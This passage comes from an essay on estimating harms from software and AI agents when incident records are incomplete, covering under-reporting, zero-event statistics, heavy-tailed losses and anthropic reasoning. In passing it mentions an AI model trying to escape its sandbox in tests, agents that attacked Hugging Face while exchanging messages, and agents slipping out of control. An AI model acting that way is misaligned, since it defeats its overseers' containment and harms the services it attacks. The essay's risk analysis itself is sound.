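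Delayed and diffuse harms are even less likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. This could count as one severe event or thousands of mild ones, depending on the definition, but the harm goes unrecorded either way.

A severe harm can also be recorded under another cause. In several aircraft accidents that investigators attributed to "mode confusion", the software worked as its designers intended but not as the pilots expected, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). If such an accident is recorded as pilot error, the deaths will appear in the aviation statistics, but a search for harms from software won't find them.

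The National Research Council cites a 1986 GAO study of more than 1,000 medical-device failures. Nine percent had caused an injury, 37 percent could have caused death or serious injury, and only 1 percent had been reported to the FDA. For every 1,000 failures, about 90 caused an injury and 10 were reported. Even if all 10 reports were about injuries, the FDA heard of only about 11 percent of the failures that caused one, close to the 10 percent in the example.

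That study is old and doesn't separate serious injuries from minor ones. More recent British figures suggest that serious harm also goes unrecorded. A 2018 Gresham College lecture gives the official count of events that seriously harm or kill patients as 10,800 a year, which is lower than the lecturers' own estimate. The lecturers also mention an analysis of one patient who averaged 100 incidents a year for seven years. These figures include every kind of medical error, so they show that hospitals miss serious events as well as trivial ones, but not how many of those events involve software.

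### MacKenzie's count of computer-related deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made an early attempt to count deaths from computers in *Computer-related accidental death* (1994). He gathered reports of fatal accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992 and arrived at about 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000.

| Main cause | Share of deaths | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | More than 90% | 1,000 |
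| Physical faults, such as electrical interference | About 4% | 45 |
| Software errors | About 3% | 30 |

All but about two of the deaths in MacKenzie's total for software errors happened in one event. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. According to the National Research Council, a government investigation found that a Patriot missile battery had failed to intercept the Scud because of a software error.

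MacKenzie thought his sources were more likely to have missed undramatic accidents, such as an industrial machine killing one worker, than the loss of an airliner. This matters for the total because a few aircraft disasters accounted for most of the deaths he found. Suppose five disasters killed 1,000 people and were all recorded, and the records also include 100 accidents that killed one person each, only a tenth of the true number. Adding the missing accidents would raise the number of fatal accidents almost tenfold, from 105 to 1,005. The number of deaths would less than double, from 1,100 to 2,000, and the worst accident would be the same.

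So under-recording of this kind would mean many more events, moderately more harm and no change in the worst outcome. But this result depends on the disasters being fully recorded *as computer-related*, which depends on how their causes were attributed. According to an outline of the paper by the blogger yabrielus (2018), MacKenzie concluded that design faults alone rarely caused a fatal accident. Most deaths had several causes, so someone had to decide which one to count.

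Deciding which deaths to count can change the total more than the missing accidents do. Counting only software errors gives about 30 deaths. Adding every death that involved a poor fit between people and computers gives more than 1,000, roughly 35 times as many. By comparison, the top of MacKenzie's range is only about twice his central figure. The larger count is too high as a measure of bad software, since operators also make mistakes with well-designed machines, but the smaller one is too low if confusing displays and misleading messages count as design failures.

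Martin, who reviewed the book in which MacKenzie reprinted the study, calls its definitions narrow because they exclude deaths in computer manufacturing and deaths from computers used in weapons. MacKenzie did include military accidents, such as the Dhahran deaths, but he counted only accidental deaths, which leaves out people killed on purpose with computer-guided weapons. His study therefore doesn't measure how many people computers have helped to kill.

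### Two arguments from the same gap

People draw opposite conclusions from an incomplete record. Each conclusion depends on an assumption about severe events that the record itself can't confirm.

| Argument | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The record is incomplete, so the danger must be worse than the precedents | The missing events did a large share of the harm | Severe events that the record missed and a fuller source or a later search found |
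| The known cases are mild, so the unknown ones are too | A severe event was at least as likely to be recorded as a mild one | A measured chance of recording for severe events, and enough time for slow harms to appear |

#### Reassurance from mild cases

The computer scientist Tony Hoare used MacKenzie's study to reassure his colleagues. In a 1996 paper, which Regehr quotes on his blog, Hoare wrote that incorrect programs had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted", since software errors had caused only "ten or so" of "several thousand" computer-related deaths. MacKenzie's figures were about 30 of 1,100, so both of Hoare's numbers make software errors look rarer than the study found. But MacKenzie's share, about 3 percent, is still small enough for Hoare's argument.

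Regehr, a computer scientist, wrote 16 years later that as far as he knew, the number of deaths reliably attributed to software was still not hugely larger than ten. One of his readers replied that medical scanners alone must account for more than 100 a year, but neither of them offered a count.

Shape of Code's *The 520’th post* reprints a 2005 essay whose author searched British accident statistics and found no deaths attributed directly to software. The author also searched the US air-accident database from January 2000 to August 2005 for the word "software" and found 44 reports, none of which attributed an accident to a software problem.

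The British result is weak evidence. If the statistics have no heading for software, any deaths it causes will be recorded in small numbers under other headings, a possibility the essay itself raises. The American result is stronger evidence, because investigators examine air accidents thoroughly and are likely to notice a software fault that brought down a plane. But it depends on how they classify mode confusion, and it applies only to aviation, where the National Research Council says many people credit strict software certification for the excellent safety record.

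A record with no severe cases is reassuring only if severe cases would have appeared in it. Suppose a catalogue has 200 entries, all mild, and someone suspects that 5 percent of all events are severe. If severe and mild events were equally likely to be recorded, the chance of finding no severe ones among 200 would be less than 1 in 20,000, so the suspicion would almost certainly be wrong. If severe events were only a hundredth as likely to be recorded as mild ones, the chance would be about 90 percent, and the 200 entries would be almost no evidence against the suspicion.

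The assumption behind the argument holds for road crashes. For AI agents, nobody has measured how an incident's chance of being recorded varies with its severity, and OpenAI's two "critical" incidents took months to surface, which gives little reason to trust the assumption. Developers could test it by comparing the severity of incidents they noticed at once with that of incidents they found later by searching their logs. If the later finds are no worse, that would support the argument.

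The period a record covers also matters. *The 520'th post*, written for the blog's tenth anniversary, also observed that no accident killing more than 100 people had been attributed to faults in software. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed their noses down. That is more than ten times MacKenzie's figure for deaths from software errors up to 1992. Some would call the cause a flaw in the aircraft's design rather than a fault in its software, but without that distinction the observation is no longer true.

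#### Alarm from missing cases

The opposite argument rests on a true premise, that the record is incomplete. But how much harm the missing events add depends on how harm is distributed across events. If each of the 100 severe events in the invented example did 10,000 units of harm and all were recorded, the record would still be missing 98 percent of the events, but these would add only 1 percent to the total harm.

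Self-harm involving chatbots shows how large the gap between recorded and estimated harms can be. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 is more than 600,000 times the six individual cases in the AI Incident Database. It would be wrong to multiply the recorded deaths by the same number, because such conversations usually come to public attention through a death or a lawsuit. Some deaths are probably missing from the record, since a family may never read the conversations, but finding out how many would take a study of deaths. The researchers recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms this private.

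A similar mistake is to treat software's share of medical device recalls as its share of deaths from device failures. A company may recall a device for a software fault that never hurt anyone, and most deaths may involve devices that nobody recalled. According to the National Research Council, the FDA's MAUDE database recorded almost 30,000 deaths from device failures between 1985 and 2005. A separate FDA study found that faulty software caused 7.7 percent of device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Multiplying the two gives about 2,300 deaths from software, and allowing for unreported failures would give far more, but both estimates would rest on this mistake.

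An estimate that already includes unreported crashes also shouldn't be raised again for under-reporting, because that would correct for the same gap twice. Gaps in the record don't affect estimates that come from other sources. For example, the rate at which Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in Anthropic's tests doesn't depend on how many incidents public catalogues include.

The true harm rate may be no higher than the recorded rate, even if some harms are missing from the record. If many people run a company's agents on their own computers, and the company's figures therefore leave out half of the harms and half of the runs, the recorded rate is still correct. It is too low only if the figures leave out a larger share of the harms than of the runs.

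The argument that unrecorded harms make the risk greater is strongest when someone has found severe events missing from the record, such as the Therac-25 injuries that AECL knew about but other hospitals did not. The 50 or so incidents that California says OpenAI had not made public are weaker support because their severity is unknown.

Both arguments also leave out the harm that software prevents. MacKenzie thought computers make people safer in many settings, including industrial automation, and Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm avoided. Incident catalogues don't record the crashes that a self-driving car prevents. Someone deciding whether to use the software needs figures for both the harm it causes and the harm it prevents, and the second is usually harder to estimate.

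### Harms without a precedent

Better record-keeping could have captured harms that went unrecorded, but not a harm without precedent, because it hasn't happened. Missing incidents, even 10,000 of them, make an unprecedented catastrophe more likely only if they share a mechanism with it, meaning that the same fault or chain of steps could lead to both. People often treat the gap in the record as evidence by itself.

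The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiation therapy machines shared a software error that only tripped fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 but gave patients fatal overdoses on the Therac-25. A record of the tripped fuses would have been good evidence of danger in the newer machine before anyone died. Even a long record of billing errors in the same hospitals would not have been good evidence of that danger, because the billing errors did not come from the same fault.

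Sometimes the mechanism of harm lies mostly outside the software. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed him. The researchers regard the mistake as ordinary and attribute the severity to the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm an alarm before sending armed police. Unrecorded false alarms at schools with the same procedure would be evidence that a student could be shot, and much stronger evidence than false alarms at a school where a guard first looks in the bag.

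In 2004, a countdown timer in the software at a Californian air traffic control centre reached zero and shut down voice contact between controllers and aircraft over a wide area. The National Research Council reports that the backup failed within a minute and that, at least five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented a crash. The FAA already knew about the bug and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but they hadn't. If other centres with the same software had also been skipping restarts without anyone recording it, a collision was more likely than it would seem from the one known failure.

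Even when near misses and accidents share a mechanism, finding more near misses doesn't always raise the estimate of accidents. Suppose a record shows 10 near misses and 1 accident in a year, and a search of old logs finds another 90 near misses but no more accidents. Near misses are then ten times as common as the record showed but much less likely to turn into accidents, so the best estimate is still one accident a year.

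The estimate does change if the chance of escalation comes from separate evidence. If engineers have tested the last safeguard and found that it fails once in 50 uses, 10 near misses a year would mean an accident about every five years, and 100 would mean two a year. An investigator who finds many unrecorded near misses therefore needs to know what stopped each one and how reliably it would stop another.

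One can also argue that an unprecedented harm is possible without assuming that any incidents went unrecorded. In 2007 the National Research Council identified plants that handle hazardous materials as the places where software had the greatest potential to contribute to thousands of deaths, although software had not been implicated in any disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Bhopal. Software was already widely used to monitor and control such plants, and a release from any one of 123 chemical plants in the United States could expose more than a million people. The council based its concern on these two facts, which do not depend on how many minor software faults the plants had failed to report.

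A history of mild harms can also be a poor guide to future risk because the systems have changed. The National Research Council argues that automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe, since people use it to control things they couldn't manage unaided. In a highly automated air traffic control centre, for example, more aircraft would be flying closer together when the software failed, perhaps too many for the controllers to handle. Even a long, complete record from less automated centres would contain no failure of that kind.

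MacKenzie adds in the outline that people's beliefs about safety can change the danger. People who believe computers are dangerous take precautions and have fewer accidents, but if they come to believe computers are safe, they may drop those precautions, and the next accident can be worse. A low count of past deaths may therefore be partly due to safeguards that people later remove because the count is low.

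## What a record without a catastrophe shows

None of the catalogues contains a case of autonomous software killing thousands of people or doing damage on that scale. How reassuring this is depends on how many chances such a catastrophe has had to happen and how likely somebody would have been to record it.

### How high the rate could still be

Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) when keyhole surgery was spreading fast and surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death. They recommended a simple formula, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a complication has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, its probability is at most 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

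The rule assumes that surgeons notice every complication. An incident record can miss a catastrophe, so the formula must also account for the inclusion probability. Let *p* be the chance that one run of an agent causes a catastrophe, and *d* the chance that the record would include it.

1. One run adds a catastrophe to the record with probability *p* × *d*, and adds nothing with probability 1 − *pd*.
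2. If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that *n* runs add nothing is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. When *pd* is small, this is very close to e^(−*npd*).
3. That chance is 5 percent when *npd* is about 3.

Solving for *p* gives the limit:

**95% upper limit on p = 3 / (n × d)**

If a million runs leave no catastrophe on record, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 3 per million if the record would include every catastrophe and 30 per million if it would include one in ten. If the true rate were higher, a blank record would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a version for other confidence levels, which replaces the 3 with 2.3 for 90 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent.

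*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. The first question concerns *d* and the second *n*. *Missing data as data* illustrates the first with burglaries. If 99 percent of a city's people answer a survey and all say they weren't burgled, burglary there must be rare, but the same answer from only 10 percent is much weaker evidence. In a city of 100,000, the upper limits on burglary would be about 3 and 30 burgled people per 100,000, respectively. These limits hold only if the people who didn't answer were no more likely to have been burgled than those who did.

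In the formula, *d* has to be the inclusion probability for catastrophes, not for ordinary incidents. Even an explosion that killed thousands of people would be included only if somebody traced it to the software.

An upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators want companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that were found only after a drug went on sale. If 1,000 patients took the drug in trials and none had the side effect, the rule gives a frequency of 3 in 1,000, even if the true frequency is one in a million. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, chosen to keep the largest expected error small. For a million fully recorded runs, that gives 0.4 per million, well below the rule of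 three's upper limit of 3 per million.

At a rate just under the limit of 3 per million, another million runs of the agents would produce about three catastrophes, and ten million would produce about thirty. However many runs a record without a catastrophe covers, it can't rule out about three catastrophes in the same number of future runs.

### When the software or its use changes

The formula treats every run as having the same chance of disaster. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital where two serious complications occurred among about 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4 percent. The hospital then required a specialist to check an X-ray before anyone used a tube, and the next 125 tubes caused no known complications. Only those 125 count as evidence about the new procedure, so the formula's upper limit on its complication rate is 2.4 percent, six times the old rate.

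Their formula gives a risk of 0.32 percent for the new procedure, which they take as a sign that the risk fell. That interpretation is too generous, because even if the new check had made no difference, there would have been about a 61 percent chance of 125 tubes passing without a complication.

Developers change their software much more often than hospitals change their procedures. If a developer replaces an agent's model after a million clean runs, and the new version then completes 20,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 150 per million. The older runs are still evidence about faults that both versions share, but the record doesn't show which faults those are. Safe treatments on the Therac-20 were poor evidence about the Therac-25, which lacked the older machine's separate protective circuits.

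A record without a catastrophe in one use is weak evidence that another use is safe. A million runs in which agents summarised documents put no useful limit on the risk from agents that can transfer money. They also put no useful limit on the risk when someone tries to cause harm, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly.

Runs may also not be independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages. If runs come in batches of 1,000 that succeed or fail together, a million runs count as only 1,000 trials, and the limit is 3 failures per thousand batches. Some faults appear only at a particular time. A countdown timer shut down a Californian air traffic control centre, and tests shorter than the countdown would have missed the fault, however many were run.

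### What silence should do to an existing suspicion

People often already have a reason to suspect that an event occurred, such as a known weakness in a system. Bayes' rule gives how far an empty record should lower that suspicion. This invented example uses 1,000 similar situations, each starting with a 20 percent chance that the event occurred.

| | Record would include 90% of such events | Record would include 20% |
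|---|---|---|
| Event occurred and has an entry | 180 | 40 |
| Event occurred but has no entry | 20 | 160 |
| No event | 800 | 800 |
| All situations without an entry | 820 | 960 |
| Share of these in which the event occurred | 2.4% | 16.7% |

Finding no catastrophe in a good record lowers the probability from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, but finding none in a poor record lowers it only to 16.7 percent, so in that case the person's estimate should change little.

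In both cases, an empty record lowers the probability that a catastrophe has happened. Leaving aside false reports, it can't raise that probability, because if nothing happened there would be no entry. A poor record is therefore less reassuring when empty, but it isn't evidence of danger. If someone is more worried after looking at an empty record, the extra worry must come from something else.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. People with no firm view may choose a prior meant to express ignorance, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors of this kind can lead to conflicting advice. After a million clean and fully recorded runs, for example, a standard prior that treats every rate as equally likely puts the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next million at 50 percent. The Jeffreys prior, also standard,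 puts it at 29 percent. Both figures would be far too high for a program that sorts email and might be too low for one that controls a chemical plant.

The paper recommends using everything known about the case and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Deliberately pessimistic figures can lead to bad decisions later. Quigley and colleagues describe an established treatment with a complication rate of 1 in 1,000 and a new one that doctors have used 500 times without complications. Anyone who treated the upper limit for the new treatment, 6 in 1,000, as its actual rate would reject it as six times more dangerous, although it may well be safer.

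Before looking at the incident record, people can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from facts such as what the software can reach, what its safeguards do and how it behaved in tests. Two people may weigh these facts differently and still disagree after seeing that the record contains no catastrophe. If each states their starting probability, others can see how much the record changed it.

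### Losses that a single event can dominate

People usually estimate the expected loss from an incident by averaging the losses on record. This works when the largest losses aren't much bigger than typical ones, as with scraped bumpers, but it works badly when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, huge losses make up a large part of the total.

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of such losses. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1), and losses above some level *K* contribute α/(α − 1) × *K*^(1−α) to that average. Dividing the second by the first gives their share:

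**share of expected loss above K = K^(1−α)**

The table uses a *K* of 1,000, so it concerns losses more than a thousand times the smallest.

| α | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 | Share of expected loss above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in a billion | One in a million |

Losses above 1,000 barely affect the expected total when α is 3, but when α is 1.2 they account for a quarter of it, even though only one event in 4,000 is that large. A complete record of 500 events with α at 1.2 would have an 88 percent chance of containing no loss above 1,000. The average loss in a record without one would be about 4.5, compared with a true average of 6, so the record would understate the danger even though no event was missing from it.

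#### What two thousand years of war show

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined this problem in the history of war. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. When they fitted a curve to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, its tail exponent, α, was about 0.67. If α is 1 or below, the curve's average death toll is infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive.

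They solved this by stretching the scale so that the world's population, then 7.2 billion, lay at infinity. They fitted the curve on that scale and converted the result back to deaths, which gave a finite average. They call this the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data.

They also scaled each war to the population of 2015, so a war that killed a tenth of humanity in the year 800 counts as 720 million deaths. Among wars above 145,000 deaths on that scale, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the historical average of 17.7 million. At other thresholds the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88, and without the scaling it ranged from 1.6 to 7.5. According to the version in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the true mean is likely to be at least three times the historical average.

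These figures are much more consistent about the direction of the error than about its size. Much of the difference comes from wars deadlier than any on record, so it depends on whether the curve still holds where there are no data. The direction is easier to trust because a short history of heavy-tailed events probably lacks the worst possible case.

Cirillo and Taleb also tested how much missing wars matter. They randomly removed up to 10 percent of the large conflicts, repeating this 100,000 times, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials. It rose above 1 only when most of the removed wars were among the very largest, such as the two world wars. Likewise, adding thousands of unrecorded minor harms to an incident catalogue would barely change an estimate of its tail, but adding a single missing harm of extreme size could change it a great deal.

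A quiet period is also weak evidence that risk has fallen when the largest events are rare. Wars with more than 5 million deaths came on average 93 years apart, so Cirillo and Taleb consider sixty years without one far too short to show that such wars have become less likely. If these wars happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52 percent. The main catalogues of AI incidents go back less than a decade.

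#### How uncertain α is

Even with 331 wars, α could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.80. A shorter record leaves far more doubt. With 50 losses and a true α of 1.2, estimates would typically range from about 0.87 to 1.53, which is wide enough to support either reassuring or alarming conclusions. At 1.53, losses above 1,000 make up less than 3 percent of the expected loss. At 0.87, the formula gives no finite average, so the expected loss depends entirely on how large the worst possible event could be.

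Selection bias also distorts estimates of α. A record that over-represents severe events makes α look smaller than it is, so the tail seems too heavy, while concealment of the worst events has the opposite effect. Incident catalogues also mix deaths, money and damaged reputations, which have no common scale for fitting a curve. Whether losses from autonomous software are heavy-tailed remains an open question, though software that runs in many places at once could plausibly cause one very large loss where a machine would cause many small ones.

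### Whether near misses predict disasters

When a record contains no disasters, people often judge risk from its many small mishaps. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, offered a rule for this in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Of 330 similar accidents, he claimed, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing mishaps at the bottom would prevent deaths at the top in the same proportion.

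Later researchers couldn't find Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check how he arrived at the numbers. His "major" injuries also included any case reported to an insurer or the state's compensation office, and most of those were far from fatal, so the ratio can't be used to estimate deaths, let alone disasters that kill many people at once. And he meant 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, such as one worker slipping repeatedly on the same floor, rather than all the accidents at a factory.

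Counting all incidents together can hide the risk of the most serious ones. In a hypothetical factory, workers suffer 3,000 small cuts and there are 10 gas leaks each year. If better gloves halve the cuts, total mishaps fall by almost 50 percent, but an explosion is as likely as before. Slips and strained backs at a refinery likewise have little to do with whether a tower overflows with flammable liquid. Yet after an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

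Applying the ratio to AI incidents would repeat this mistake. Dividing the 9,001 incidents in the merged catalogue by 330 gives a meaningless figure of 27, because the catalogue combines deepfakes, car crashes and refused loans, which have different chances of being recorded.

The rates of minor and major events rise and fall together when the events share a mechanism and only circumstances determine how bad the result is. If a coding agent misreads a file path and deletes the wrong folder, the harm depends on what was in the folder. So if agents delete worthless folders more often, there is also a greater chance that one will some day delete a hospital's records.

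It is harder to show that a particular near miss was a warning. After a storage tank explodes, investigators search its files and nearly always find earlier trouble, but few people search the files of tanks that didn't explode. Suppose 10 of 100 tanks explode and 8 of those 10 had earlier leaks. To judge whether leaks are a warning, we also need to know how many of the other 90 tanks leaked.

| | Leaks were no warning | Leaks were a warning |
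|---|---|---|
| Exploded tanks with earlier leaks | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other tanks with earlier leaks | 72 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Chance of explosion for a tank with leaks | 10% | 31% |
| Chance of explosion for a tank without leaks | 10% | 3% |

The investigators would write the same report in both cases. Only the row about the other tanks shows whether anyone should have acted on the leaks. The agent incidents of 2026 may be precursors of something worse, but there is no disaster to compare them with, so the argument for treating them as warnings has to be based on how they happened.

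The zero-event limit helps a little here because it can apply to near misses as well as to runs. If 80 losses of control over agents have led to no catastrophe, the chance that another would lead to one is at most about 4 percent, provided the 80 cases were independent and equally dangerous. They probably weren't equally dangerous. The 4 percent is also an upper limit, and it would be alarming as an estimate.

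### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

No one would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that history therefore makes such events look rarer than they are. "Anthropic" refers to what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and the shadow is the set of past events that would have prevented them from existing.

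One of their examples is an eruption like that of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. They assume a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a million years and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives it. Of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 50 would have one, and people would survive on 5 of them. People would then remain on 55 planets, and those on only 5 of the 55 (9 percent) would find an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times that figure.

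With *P* for the chance of the event and *Q* for the chance of surviving it, the general formula is:

**true chance / chance that survivors see = (1 − P + PQ) / Q**

As *Q* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

In a well-known argument, the physicists Hut and Rees reasoned that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies than colliders produce for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues reply that people could only have observed a history in which the Earth survived. They recommend evidence that doesn't depend on the Earth's survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids or counts of exploding stars in other galaxies.

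#### The replies

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but argues that it is no reason to raise estimates based on history. Someone who already knows the true chance can use the factor of 5.5 to predict what survivors will typically find. But people who study the geological record want to infer that chance from what happened.

Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption, and the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which they survived. If the chance of an eruption were 1 in 2 per period, the probability of exactly one eruption in eleven periods would be about 0.5 percent. If the chance were 1 in 11, it would be about 39 percent. The 10 percent chance of survival multiplies both figures equally, so the record is still about 72 times as likely under the lower chance of eruption, just as it would be if survival were certain.

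According to Thomas, two effects cancel. Among survivors, the observed frequency of catastrophes tends to be lower than the true rate, but long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Ćirković and colleagues leave out the second effect. He calls this omission a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the latest evidence arrived.

Someone might still object that survivors could only have observed survival. If a net has six-inch holes, a fisher who catches only large fish learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas answers that the size of a net's holes normally doesn't depend on which fish live in the pond, whereas humanity's long survival depends directly on how often fatal events occur. He also imagines a woman on Mars who studies Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She would clearly treat a long quiet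 past as evidence of low danger. A person on Earth knows the same facts about eruptions, so it is hard to see why they should conclude otherwise.

The Cold War's peaceful end is evidence that the nuclear danger was lower, although people sometimes say it isn't, because nobody would be alive to discuss a bad end. Jessica Taylor shows this with a calculation in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She compares a world in which a cold war has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction with one in which the chance is 10 percent, and treats the two as equally likely at first. The chance of survival is 1 percent in the dangerous world and 90 percent in the safer one, so for people who find themselves alive afterwards, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the safer world.

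She gets this result from both of the leading theories of anthropic reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if a universe had been picked at random and they had then been picked at random from its inhabitants. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to universes with more inhabitants. Before people take their survival into account, the probability of the dangerous world is 50 percent under the first assumption and about 44 percent under the second. Once they do, both assumptions give the same probability, because all the surviving worlds in her example have the same population. The results could differ if the populations did.

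The replies are stronger than the original argument, at least for estimating a steady rate from a long history, but they don't settle the wider dispute. Thomas says a full analysis depends on a contested choice about how to set probabilities before people know who or where they are. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose another framework in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* and apply it to how common life is in the universe.

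#### Why the argument doesn't excuse an empty incident record

Even if Ćirković and colleagues were right, their argument would apply only to events that could leave no observers. A software failure that killed 10,000 people would leave billions of witnesses. In their formula, *Q* would be 1, so the ratio would also be 1, however likely the event was. The shadow therefore can't explain why the catalogues contain no catastrophe of that size.

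They concentrate on natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, and say that the distant past generally holds little information about dangers people create. Taylor's essay adds Michael Vassar's argument that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so if such wars were common, people should expect to find traces of earlier ones.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the risk of extinction caused by software. The systems that might be capable of it are new or don't exist yet, so hardly any past runs carried that risk.

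Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. Thomas compares two researchers. One seeks out ten people aged 100 and notes that none has died of a heart attack. The other chose ten young people at random, all of whom then reached 100. Only the second researcher has learned something about the diet of the people studied. A survey of companies about losses from AI agents can go wrong in the same way if it reaches only companies still in business. Whoever runs the survey should start from a list of companies that were using agents at some earlier date, and find out what happened to those that have since closed.

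## Telling others what the record shows

An accurate count can still mislead readers. Experiments on how people judge risk show some of the mistakes they make, although one of the most famous findings has not held up well.

### Judging frequency from the news

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, which cause of death in each of 106 pairs was more common in the United States, and how many times more common it was. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students chose strokes. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed about 25 times as many people as strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many.

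In another experiment, 74 students estimated the number of deaths from each cause directly. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. As a guide, the researchers first told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The group given the larger number had higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. People may have started from the number they were given and adjusted it too little. A catalogue's total could affect readers in the same way, even with a footnote explaining that most incidents are missing.

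The researchers also read 184 days of the local newspaper, which reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide was more common. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic repeated the exercise in 1979 with two newspapers on opposite coasts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide. People's estimates of deaths closely followed the number of deaths in the papers. With the true number of deaths held constant, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Slovic and colleagues caution that the papers and public opinion could each influence the other, since editors may print what people already think is important.

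*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original American data together with later studies of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The original finding that the media over-represent dramatic causes of death held in all three countries. But people overestimated dramatic causes more than undramatic ones only in the American data, and the combined evidence favoured no difference by about 7 to 1. People's estimates depended more on the deaths they knew of in their social circles than on media coverage.

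Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) found that news coverage is still out of proportion to deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the 2023 American deaths it studied but received 7 percent of the coverage in three large news outlets.

Pachur's result concerns estimates of frequency, so news coverage may still affect how much people worry. The result also may not extend to AI agents. Almost everyone knows somebody who has had heart disease, but few people know anyone harmed by an agent, so most have to rely largely on the news.

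Warning readers about biased coverage probably won't help much. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants badly wrong answers from earlier participants and asked for better ones. They told some of the new participants how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. On average, 54 percent of those who got this explanation improved on the earlier answer, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't. A writer who knows the direction and rough size of a bias should therefore correct the figure instead of just noting the bias.

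### What readers overlook

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. For some students, the researchers removed three of the six main causes from the diagram. Those students' estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8 percent to 47 percent, but it only doubled, and professional mechanics did almost as badly.

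Someone reading a catalogue of deepfakes and car crashes is likely to underestimate the gradual harms it excludes. The writer should name those harms, because a general remark that "other harms may exist" is unlikely to be enough.

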